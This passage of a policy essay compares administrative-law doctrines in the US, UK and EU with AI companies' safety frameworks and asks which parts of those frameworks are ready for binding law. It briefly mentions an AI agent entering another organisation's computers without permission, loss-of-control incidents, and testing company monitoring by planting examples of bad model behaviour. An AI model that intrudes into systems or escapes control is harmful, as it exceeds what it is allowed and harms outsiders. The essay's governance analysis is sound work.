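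In *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Accardi was entitled to try to prove that the Attorney General had dictated the Board of Immigration Appeals' decision in his case. The regulations required the Board to use its own judgment, and the Attorney General had to follow them until he changed them. Accardi got his hearing but lost, because the trial judge found that the Board's members had made up their own minds. The principle that an agency must follow its own regulations is still called the *Accardi* doctrine.

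The *Accardi* doctrine is weaker for internal instructions. In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), a tax official recorded conversations with a man suspected of bribing him, without the approval that the tax service's manual required. The Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use the recordings. No statute or constitutional rule required the approval, and the Court worried that agencies would write fewer safeguards into their manuals if judges excluded evidence for every breach.

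English courts have gone further in enforcing policies that are not regulations. Between April 2006 and September 2008, the British government's published policy was that once foreign prisoners had served their sentences, it would normally release them while it arranged their deportation. As the UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* recounts, the Home Office admitted that officials had applied an unpublished policy that effectively reversed this presumption of release.

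In *Walumba Lumba (Congo) 1 and 2 v Secretary of State* (2011), six of the nine UK Supreme Court justices held that the Home Office had unlawfully detained two men by applying an unpublished policy that conflicted with its published one. Lord Dyson, who gave the leading judgment, wrote that officials must follow a published policy unless they have good reason not to. The government also had to publish enough for a person to argue against detention before officials decided, according to the Law Gazette's *Damages*. The two men won only £1 each, because the Home Office could have detained them lawfully under the published policy. Two months later, the court ruled in *Kambadzi v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011) that the Home Office also had to carry out the regular detention reviews its policy promised.

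The rule in EU law comes from a case about a cartel of companies that made insulated pipes for district heating. The European Commission published guidelines in January 1998 on how it would calculate fines. That October, it applied them to the cartel, which had ended before the guidelines existed. The companies complained that the guidelines had led to higher fines than they could have expected.

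In *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), the European Court of Justice explained that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes guidelines on fines. If it departs from them in a particular case, it has to give reasons that are compatible with treating companies equally. Smulders (2009) quotes a later ruling in which the EU's lower court attributed this effect to the Commission's "adoption and publication" of the guidelines, not to any status they had as rules of law. The pipe makers in *Dansk Rørindustri* still lost, because the court held that companies cannot count on a regulator to keep fines at their old level and that these companies could reasonably have foreseen a tougher method.

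Under all three legal systems, an authority must follow its policy while the policy lasts but may change it. An AI company could adopt the same rule by promising to apply the published version of its framework to every decision, and to depart from it only for reasons that it publishes at the time. Such a promise would have made a difference at OpenAI in August 2026, when the company was already working to stricter unpublished standards for a Critical model. It would do little about amendments, which the companies control and can make without notice. Under *Dansk Rørindustri*, even a public authority may apply a new policy to old conduct if the change was foreseeable.

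The reasons behind the rule are harder to apply to safety frameworks. The English and European courts rely heavily on fairness to individuals, such as the detainee who cannot argue his case under a secret policy or the cartel member fined more than another in the same position. No one is in a comparable position under a safety framework. Releasing a model exposes everyone to roughly the same risk, so no one can complain of unequal treatment, and few people have arranged their lives around the framework.

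Holding authors to what they publish may also discourage them from publishing. After *Lumba*, the UK Human Rights Blog's *Purpose, policy and publication* (2011) asked whether the ruling might drive government policy "further underground", and the US Supreme Court had a similar worry in *Caceres*. AI companies have the same incentive to promise less. But if a British official responded by publishing nothing, the undisclosed policy could make the use of the power unlawful under *Silver* and *Purdy*. A developer that is too small for the American state laws and outside the EU's rules faces no legal consequence for publishing nothing.

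### Leaving room for exceptions

Courts have also stopped public authorities from following their policies too rigidly. The leading English case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, which the House of Lords decided in 1970. Parliament had given the Board of Trade discretion to pay grants to businesses that bought new equipment. To save work, the Board decided not to pay for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, so it received no grant for them.

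The House of Lords upheld the refusal. Lord Reid reasoned that a department that handles many applications will almost certainly develop a policy, which may be precise enough to call a rule, but that the department must still be willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. Refusing even to consider an exception would be unlawful. Lawyers call this "fettering" a discretion, and judges forbid it because Parliament asked the official to exercise judgment in each case.

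An authority breaks the law if it ignores its published policy or applies it without thinking. These two rules work together. The official starts from the policy, which decides the ordinary case, but anyone may argue that a case is different, and the official must consider the argument. An official who then departs from the policy needs a good reason. The Law Gazette reports that the Supreme Court took this approach in *Lumba*, where it allowed the Home Secretary to have a policy on what she would normally do.

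The rule against fettering discretion does not apply to Anthropic or OpenAI, because no legislature has given them a discretion to exercise for the public. A company may bind itself as tightly as it likes, and it may want to do so for a few decisions. For example, a company that promises never to release the weights of a model that helps novices build biological weapons needs no procedure for considering exceptions.

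For most other rules, the practical reason for *British Oxygen*, that nobody can foresee every case, also applies to companies. Companies often deal with this by using soft words throughout, such as "may" and "as appropriate". The English approach is as flexible but less vague, because the rule is firm and its author openly justifies each exception.

However, British Oxygen had to persuade a Board of Trade official who had no stake in its cylinders, whereas an AI company that wants to depart from its own framework decides on its own request. A company that borrowed the English approach would need to give decisions on exceptions to a body that does not benefit from them, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, or at least require that body's consent.

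### Guidance that companies dare not ignore

An American agency that wants to impose new duties on the public normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them. It can issue guidance without taking these steps, because guidance is not supposed to bind anyone outside the agency. This creates a temptation to use guidance to impose duties that should go through the rulemaking process.

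In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued guidance on how often factories and power stations should monitor their emissions. State permitting officials were to check whether existing monitoring was good enough and require more where it was not. Power companies and trade associations sued. The EPA replied that the document was not final or binding, and pointed to a closing paragraph that described it as guidance only.

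In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the D.C. Circuit set aside an entire EPA guidance document. It called the closing paragraph boilerplate and said the rest read "like a ukase", a Russian emperor's decree. The court paid more attention to how the EPA used the document than to its label. A document is binding in practice if an agency bases enforcement on it or leads states to believe that it will reject permits that do not conform. The EPA had broadened its earlier regulation through the guidance and should have invited comments first.

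Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, studied why companies follow guidance that they are legally free to ignore. For *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), which grew out of a report to the government, he interviewed 135 people from agencies, industry and non-profit groups. They were not a random sample, so the study cannot establish how common each pattern is, but it describes in detail how companies come under pressure to follow guidance.

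Parrillo found four main reasons why companies comply:

- They need the agency's approval before they can do something, such as sell a drug, and a delay may cost more than compliance.
- They deal with the same officials repeatedly and want to keep their trust.
- They employ compliance staff whose training and careers incline them to follow official advice.
- They fear an investigation, which can be ruinous even if the company would eventually win in court.

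Where these pressures were weak, companies were freer to disregard guidance. Parrillo also found that officials who refused exceptions mostly did so because they were short of time and worried that an exempted company's competitors would accuse them of favouritism, not because they wanted to evade the procedure for making rules. He recommended "principled flexibility", in which an agency explains each departure in writing and extends the same treatment to similar cases.

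Parrillo wrote his report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. In its 2017 recommendation on policy statements, the Conference advised agencies to state prominently that such documents do not bind the public and to give people a fair chance to argue for another lawful approach. It also advised them to avoid mandatory language except when describing existing law or instructing their own staff. In 2019 it recommended that agencies keep their guidance on well-organised public websites, and in 2021 that they keep withdrawn guidance available and labelled as such.

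Presidents have disagreed about how strictly to regulate agency guidance. In a 2007 bulletin, the White House budget office told agencies to post their significant guidance and to invite comments on the most economically important documents. In 2019 President Trump ordered agencies to put all their guidance in searchable databases and to treat anything missing from them as withdrawn, with some exceptions. President Biden revoked that order on his first day in office. In February 2025 the Justice Department reinstated a policy from Trump's first term that bars the department from using guidance to create obligations for anyone outside the executive branch.

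That policy covers only one department, but its principle is hard to reconcile with the administration's handling of frontier AI. No public database contains a general text of the voluntary framework for model releases, and developers have most of the reasons Parrillo gives for complying with guidance. They depend on officials for early clearance, deal with the same few people each time, and have seen what happened to Anthropic's models in June. If officials treat a model's release as improper unless its developer has taken part, a court following *Appalachian Power* could regard the framework as binding in practice. But a developer would first have to sue, and the pressures to comply also discourage suing. The EU's code of practice puts similar pressure on companies, but the Commission at least published it and consulted widely on the drafts.

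The Conference's advice on wording has to be reversed for a company's own framework. The Conference told agencies to avoid words like "must" because an agency should not command the public without a proper procedure. In a safety framework, a company commands only itself and its staff, for whom the Conference allows mandatory language. Disclaimers, which protect the public when they appear in an agency's guidance, here protect the company. Anthropic, for example, reserves its own freedom when it describes its safety goals as "not hard commitments".

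The recommendations on publication apply almost unchanged to AI safety frameworks. Anthropic already does much of what the Conference advised in 2021 by keeping an archive of earlier versions. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises to invite comments on amendments before they take effect, although this would take little effort and might expose an ambiguity such as the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. The case for consultation is weaker for a company than for an agency, since a company that tightens its own rules imposes nothing on others. It becomes stronger as legislators rely on the frameworks, because a company's internal policy then replaces rules on which the public would have had a say.

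### When courts review a private regulator

British courts can review some private bodies as if they were part of the government. The Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, which the City of London set up in 1968, supervised company takeovers under a code it had written. At the time it had no statutory powers and no contract with the companies it judged. In 1986 Datafin, a company bidding for the printing firm McCorquodale, complained that a rival bidder had broken the code by acting together with another investor. The Panel rejected the complaint, and Datafin went to court.

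In *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Datafin* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that judges could review the Panel's decisions. It rejected the Panel's argument that only bodies whose powers came from statute or the Crown were open to review, and considered the nature of the Panel's work as well as the source of its power. Sir John Donaldson, the presiding judge, remarked that the Panel operated "without visible means of legal support" but had enormous power in practice. The government had chosen to rely on it instead of legislating, and other authorities used their own legal powers to punish those who broke its code. Companies in the market had no real choice but to submit.

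Datafin still lost, because the judges found nothing wrong with the Panel's decision. To keep litigation from disrupting takeovers, they said courts would normally let the Panel's decisions stand during a bid and clarify the rules afterwards for later cases.

Later judges have limited the principle. In 1989 a filly belonging to the Aga Khan won the Oaks, a major English horse race, and the Jockey Club disqualified her after a drug test. The Club controlled nearly all British racing. The Court of Appeal still refused to review the decision, because the Aga Khan had agreed to the Club's rules by contract and the government had not made the Club part of any system of public regulation.

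American courts are more restrictive still. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a non-profit running public television channels in New York was not bound by the First Amendment, even though the city had designated it to run them. A private body's work usually makes it subject to the Constitution only if governments have traditionally and exclusively done that work. Testing AI models is too new for governments to have such a tradition.

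Some of the reasoning in *Datafin* fits frontier AI well. Governments have relied on companies' frameworks where they might have legislated, and several American states now penalise companies that break them. But the Panel judged other people's bids, while OpenAI makes decisions about its own products. An English court would probably treat a decision to release a model as a business choice, even if it had great public consequences, and leave it to regulators and the ordinary law.

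*Datafin* fits better where a private organisation judges developers other than itself. If the leading companies created a joint body to certify models, and a government refused to buy uncertified ones, a British developer that failed certification could make an argument close to Datafin's. The bodies that California plans to recognise for verifying AI systems would have a similar role, although an American court would start from *Halleck*. In either country, the first party able to challenge such a body would probably be a developer it had turned down. Members of the public who thought it had approved a dangerous model would find it harder to get into court, and under the approach in *Datafin* they might get a ruling only after the model's release.

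Parliament later gave the Takeover Panel statutory powers, so its authority no longer depends on the reasoning in *Datafin*.

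## When should safety frameworks be codified?

The American state laws and the EU's AI Act turn part of a voluntary practice into binding law, but they still leave each company to set its own thresholds and make the first judgment about how much risk is acceptable. A legislature that wants to decide more of this itself must choose how precise to make its rules and when to act.

### Rules and standards

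A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is what lawyers call a standard. The legislature decides what a rule requires before anyone acts. Under a standard, drivers have to work out what is reasonable, and a court may later disagree. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two. Rules usually cost more to write, because someone has to do the research in advance. Standards cost more to use, because everyone who acts under them or judges others by them has to do some of that research themselves.

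Detailed rules suit decisions that come up often. Suppose that a detailed rule on releasing AI models costs 100 units more to write than a general duty to release them safely, and that it saves 5 units per release in legal advice and official time. The rule breaks even after 20 releases. If the law covers 12 releases a year, a rule that is obsolete after one year saves only 60 units, which is less than the extra cost of writing it, while a rule that lasts two years saves 120.

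These invented figures leave out the harm from wrong decisions, which could outweigh everything else. A rule that prevents a catastrophe is worth writing even if it applies only once. An obsolete rule may block useful models or let dangerous ones through.

Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to do what the law wants if they can easily find out in advance what it requires. This is a stronger reason to use rules for motorists than for frontier developers, which are few, employ lawyers and can talk to the regulator. But under a standard, an official who judges each case separately relies on the company's estimate of what a safeguard would cost, which the company may exaggerate.

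A rule can be simple, because Kaplow treated a law's level of detail as a separate question from whether the legislature settles its content in advance. "Publish any change 30 days before it takes effect" is a rule that is easy to write and that better AI will not make obsolete. A legislature can therefore fix some parts of a safety framework long before it knows enough to fix others.

### When a legal measure stops tracking the risk

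Many rules regulate something easy to measure instead of what matters. Winter and Bullock, in *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, call the easy measure a proxy and show how a law can fail when its proxy no longer serves the law's purpose. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers to keep them from countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. It defined supercomputers by speed, setting the limit at 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991. Commercial computers made abroad kept getting faster, and by the end of 2000 the government had raised the limit six times, to 85,000 million.

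By then, buyers could link ordinary machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. The limit burdened American exporters without keeping computing power from anyone, yet the government did not replace the measure until 2006.

Laws on frontier AI use a similar proxy, the number of computing operations used to train a model. California's threshold is 10²⁶. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from a libertarian think tank, warns that developers often double the efficiency of their methods about every 16 months. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take a tenth as many in about four and a half years. The law would then miss some dangerous models while still covering larger ones that had become ordinary.

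How much a threshold's errors matter depends on what it triggers. If it wrongly covers a harmless model, a duty to publish a framework wastes some staff time, but a ban on release could destroy a business. Combining the compute proxy with others also makes it less important. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a legislative proposal published in June, would cover companies that use more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would catch a well-funded start-up with little revenue, which California's law misses. Anthropic adds that a threshold based on what models can do may make sense later.

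Winter and Bullock recommend stating a law's purpose in its text, reviewing its measures often, and letting an agency update them quickly. California has followed only part of this advice, because its technology department reviews the definition of a frontier model every year but cannot change it.

### Regulating through a company's own plan

A legislature can avoid choosing between a detailed rule and a vague duty by making each company write its own rules and then enforcing them. The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed this model in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982). Each company would draft rules for its own circumstances, and the public could comment on them. A government agency would approve the rules or send them back if they were too weak. The company would run its own inspectorate, the agency would check that the inspectors were independent and tough, and violations of the approved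 rules would be punishable by law.

Braithwaite wanted companies to do much of the inspecting because they are often better at it. At the Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, three of the parent company's inspectors came unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and staff knew when to expect the visit. Company inspectors could also set traps. One quality manager slipped weak drug samples into his laboratory's work to see whether staff would report them or just write down "100%". An AI company could test its monitoring the same way, by planting examples of bad model behaviour.

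Braithwaite thought that purely voluntary programmes fail when compliance is expensive and brings the company no benefit. He proposed requiring the head of a company's inspectorate to tell the agency whenever management overruled the inspectorate, and making it a crime not to. The American state laws have no equivalent requirement. If they did, officials would know whether OpenAI's executives had followed the advice of its Safety Advisory Group on a particular release.

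California's law also lacks Braithwaite's approval step, which is his main protection against companies that write themselves easy rules. But approval takes time. Braithwaite cites a finding that in 1973 the American nuclear regulator took an average of six months to approve a construction permit when nobody else took part, and 29 months when an outsider had full rights to intervene. Anthropic amends its policy often, so an AI agency could keep pace more easily if it had to approve only changes that loosen a framework.

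In a 2003 article, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer studied a broader version of this approach, which they called management-based regulation. Under it, the law requires companies to plan how they will manage a risk but does not necessarily require an official to approve the plan. Drawing on programmes for food safety, industrial accidents and toxic chemicals, they concluded that this kind of regulation works best where companies differ too much for one technical rule to suit them all, and where regulators would find it hard to measure results directly.

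Frontier AI meets both conditions, but it may meet the second too fully for oversight to work well. A food inspector can test meat for bacteria to see whether a factory's plan is working, but nobody can measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, so an agency may end up checking only paperwork. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found this problem in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance coexisted with "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'".

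Regulating AI companies through plans therefore requires minimum requirements in law, officials who know enough to reject a weak plan, and a way to find out what happens inside the company. The EU comes closest to meeting these conditions, though the Commission's small staff may not be able to use its powers often.

### Four precedents

#### Britain's takeover code

Institutions in the City of London published voluntary notes on company takeovers in 1959, but bidders often ignored them. In 1968 the City replaced the notes with a fuller code and set up the Takeover Panel, the body challenged in *Datafin*. The Panel worked without statutory powers for its first 38 years.

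An EU directive of 2004 then required every member state to have a takeover authority with legal powers. Parliament gave the Panel these powers and made them permanent in the Companies Act 2006. The Panel can now demand documents, order compensation and ask a court to enforce its decisions. Although its authority is now statutory, the Panel still writes the code, so the detailed rules can change quickly.

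This is an encouraging precedent for late codification, but the Panel had two advantages over AI companies. It judged other people's bids, and it saw enough similar cases to learn which rules worked.

#### The American guidelines on recombinant DNA

In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. Two years later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that matched safety precautions to the risk of each experiment. The guidelines bound institutions that received NIH funding. Congress considered several bills that would have extended the controls to private companies, but passed none.

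Experience soon suggested that most of the early fears about recombinant DNA were exaggerated, and the NIH began relaxing its safety guidelines in 1978. The guidelines never became a general statute. Institutions that break them can lose federal funding, many companies follow them voluntarily, and some cities, beginning with Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them compulsory.

People who want to delay AI legislation can fairly cite this case, since a statute might have preserved precautions that proved unnecessary. But the NIH could withhold money from laboratories that disobeyed, whereas frontier AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers. The government could instead pressure companies through its purchases. OpenAI, for example, proposes banning federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation.

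#### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the main trade association had to accept principles and management codes on safety and pollution. At first the programme did not require outside certification or set explicit penalties.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the effect of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, on pollution in a study published in 2000. They took the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government and compared each factory's total with the level expected for its size and industry. Member companies improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that an industry has difficulty regulating itself effectively without explicit sanctions.

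The researchers could not randomly assign companies to the programme, so members may have differed from non-members in unmeasured ways. Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that members' plants polluted more, but that they had fewer accidents. One possible reason is that an accident harms a company's own plant and staff, while neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. AI companies may likewise take more care to prevent failures that would hurt them than failures that would mainly hurt others.

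#### The EU's disinformation code

Facebook, Google, Twitter and other companies signed an EU code of practice on disinformation in 2018. The European Commission reviewed the code two years later and found that companies applied it inconsistently and that there were no good indicators for judging their progress. The companies agreed to a stronger version in 2022. The same year, the EU passed the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks and pay for independent audits every year.

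The Commission brought the code into this system in 2025. Signing is still voluntary, but auditors now check whether signatories keep their commitments. The Commission can also use the code to judge whether a platform is managing its risks. Twitter left in 2023, and several large platforms dropped commitments shortly before the change. Google, for example, refused to add fact-checks to its search results and YouTube videos.

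Companies thus retreated from specific promises when those promises were about to carry legal consequences. The damage was limited because the general duty to reduce risk still applied. A legislature that codifies AI frameworks should expect a similar retreat and impose a minimum duty before penalising broken promises.

### Act now or wait?

People who want early legislation argue that voluntary commitments weaken once keeping them puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, as Anthropic's did in February 2026. A law binds competitors too, so a company can keep its commitments without losing ground to them. The companies accept part of this argument. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) called for democratic governments to determine the rules, "not private companies acting alone".

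Even before legislation passes, companies can be held liable for negligence. Kierans and colleagues point out that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, which may be more than an industry normally does. In a 1932 case, a court treated a tugboat's lack of a working radio receiver as a breach of duty, although many tugs had none. A judge could similarly use voluntary AI standards to decide what is reasonable. But negligence cases normally follow harm, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

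Sceptics of early regulation worry that it will entrench mistakes. The Reason Foundation prefers SB 53 to the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed, because the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour and disclosure can supply evidence for better laws. It also fears that companies will send officials routine summaries that nobody uses. Such sceptics accept compulsory disclosure, so they disagree with advocates of early legislation mainly about thresholds and bans.

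The Carnegie study of SB 53 likewise treats disclosure as a way to act before the evidence is complete. This works only if the required disclosures include the right evidence. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, which was among the most informative events of the year. A legislature that waits for evidence must therefore set stricter reporting requirements, or it will learn little.

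Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) take a middle position in *From Principles to Rules*. They recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to keep risks at an acceptable level, while overseeing developers closely and quickly building regulators' expertise. Rules would become more specific as good practices emerged. They would decide how specific to be for each requirement separately, and they think some requirements are ready for specific rules already, such as the categories of information that developers report. Technical details could go into regulations or industry standards, which are easier to change than statutes.

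Their advice depends on assumptions that they list. The assumptions that the risks change quickly and that companies' incentives differ from the public interest still look sound. They also assume that regulators can judge a company's safety case more easily than they can write detailed rules for it. That is probably true, but METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic suggest that judging a safety case may still be very hard. If officials cannot do it, a broad principle leaves safety decisions to the company.

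Schuett and colleagues also note that laws do not always become more specific. American nuclear regulators began with detailed rules, which were burdensome and failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. From the 1990s they moved towards broader principles.

### What the companies propose

OpenAI and Anthropic both want federal law to require published frameworks, incident reports and independent checks. They disagree about who may stop a release.

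| Subject | OpenAI, June 2026 | Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Annual compliance audits, and periodic technical assessments by certified bodies | Regular independent evaluation, starting within six months of the law |
| Government testing | Compulsory before release, once the agency is capable | An eventual aim |
| Power to block a release | None | Several options, with limits on the agency |
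| State laws on the same risks | Congress should override them | Congress should override them only with a federal law at least as strong as the proposal's strongest measures |

Under OpenAI's plan, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but the developer could release a model even if the Center objected or missed its deadline. The developer would have to publish the Center's findings and its own response to them.

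The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's plan, argues that the order of events matters most. Congress could override state laws overnight, but the testing methods, definitions and certified assessors that a federal system needs would take years to build. In the meantime, companies might face no working law. Congress could avoid this gap by leaving state laws in force until the federal system is operating.

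Both companies would benefit from rules that they can already satisfy and smaller rivals may not, which is a reason to check their proposals closely. Anthropic may not meet at least one of the requirements it proposed, that public risk reports let readers reach much the same conclusion as someone with all the evidence. Its own public report, two months after the proposal, gave readers little sign of how close the company thought it was to a doubling in the pace of research.

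### Which parts are ready?

The arguments on timing and the four precedents suggest five signs that a part of a safety framework is ready for binding law:

- Practice is stable, so most large developers have done the same thing in much the same way for two years.
- Measurement is agreed, so two competent reviewers with the same evidence would normally agree on whether a company had complied.
- Companies have repeatedly departed from the voluntary version, or loosened it shortly before it would have restricted them.
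- A failure could seriously harm outsiders, and a real incident or near miss shows how.
- Capable reviewers exist, with the independence, staff and access to check compliance in time to matter.

A component does not need to meet all five conditions to be codified. Repeated departures from a framework or the prospect of severe harm give a legislature a reason to act, and a law will work only if reviewers can measure compliance. Stable practice shows legislators what the law should say, but they can write a simple rule without it. The two-year period is a judgment, and a legislature could choose a different period.

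| Component | Practice stable? | Measurement agreed? | Repeated departures? | Severe harm possible? | Reviewers capable? | Ready for law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Largely | Yes | Yes | Indirectly | Yes | Yes |
| Notice of changes | No | Yes | Yes | Indirectly | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | No | For clear cases | Unclear | Yes | Partly | Yes, for clear cases |
| Audits | No | For procedure | Yes, though some are disputed | Indirectly | Few | In stages |
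| Thresholds | No | No | Yes | Yes | Not for the hardest cases | Duty to set them, but not the levels |
| Power to halt | No | Only for missed steps | Unclear | Yes | Partly | Limits now, and a narrow power |

Publication is the easiest commitment to codify because anyone can check whether a document exists. Not every company that made the Seoul promise to publish a framework has kept it. The state laws already require publication, and the EU could require more than a summary.

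Notice of changes is nearly as easy to codify, although no company has an established practice of giving it. Anthropic's change to its rule on insiders, days before a major release, shows why notice matters. A law could require 30 days' notice before a company loosens a rule, with an exception for emergencies. An official could check compliance by comparing the dates of the notice and the change. Neither company asked for a notice requirement in its June proposal.

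Incident reports matter more for safety but are harder to define. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that officials had no settled definition of a reportable cyber incident four years after Congress passed a reporting law in 2022. A legislature can start with cases that need little interpretation, such as an AI agent entering another organisation's computers without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. OpenAI's proposal covers incidents with "deployed models", and Anthropic's covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Neither would clearly have required a report of the Hugging Face attack, which happened a month after the companies published both proposals.

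Auditors can already check whether a company followed its procedures, but judging whether its conclusion was right takes much rarer skills. Anthropic concedes that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Legislatures could make procedural audits compulsory first, as Illinois will in 2028, and meanwhile require companies to let outside experts publish opinions on whether their conclusions are right. Anthropic also suggests that officials rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases, which would stop companies from choosing a lenient one. The Institute thinks that with only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be quicker and more independent.

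A law can require thresholds without setting their levels. It could list the risks for which every large developer must define a threshold, and require each developer to state what it will do when a model reaches one. Signatories to the EU's code are already asked to do most of this. The levels themselves are still changing too fast to codify. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, so a statute that copied the April wording would have covered about three releases before the company revised it. In Kaplow's terms, and with the figures used earlier, that statute would have cost 100 units and saved 15. A level would be ready to codify once several developers had used it through a few generations of models and independent reviewers had reached consistent results with it.

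The power to halt a release does not meet the tests for a general rule, because experts cannot yet agree on how much risk is too much. But the US government has already used such a power, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes this as a shift towards ad hoc control. The question is therefore whether the power should have published limits. Congress could now set them by specifying who may order a halt, how long it lasts without a judge's approval, and when the developer must receive reasons.

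The law could also allow a halt when a developer has skipped a required evaluation, since officials can establish that without measuring the risk. Anthropic's proposal includes this ground, and would also allow a halt when the developer or its evaluator finds that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. However, one of the proposal's suggested limits would stop the agency from relying on its own assessment of risk. That limit guards against political favouritism, as does the suggestion that the agency should have to ask a court for an order, but it would leave the agency unable to act if a lenient evaluator missed a serious danger. Until officials and evaluators can measure the risk better, the law could cover that case by letting the agency order a short emergency halt based on its own evidence, which would end unless a court confirmed it.
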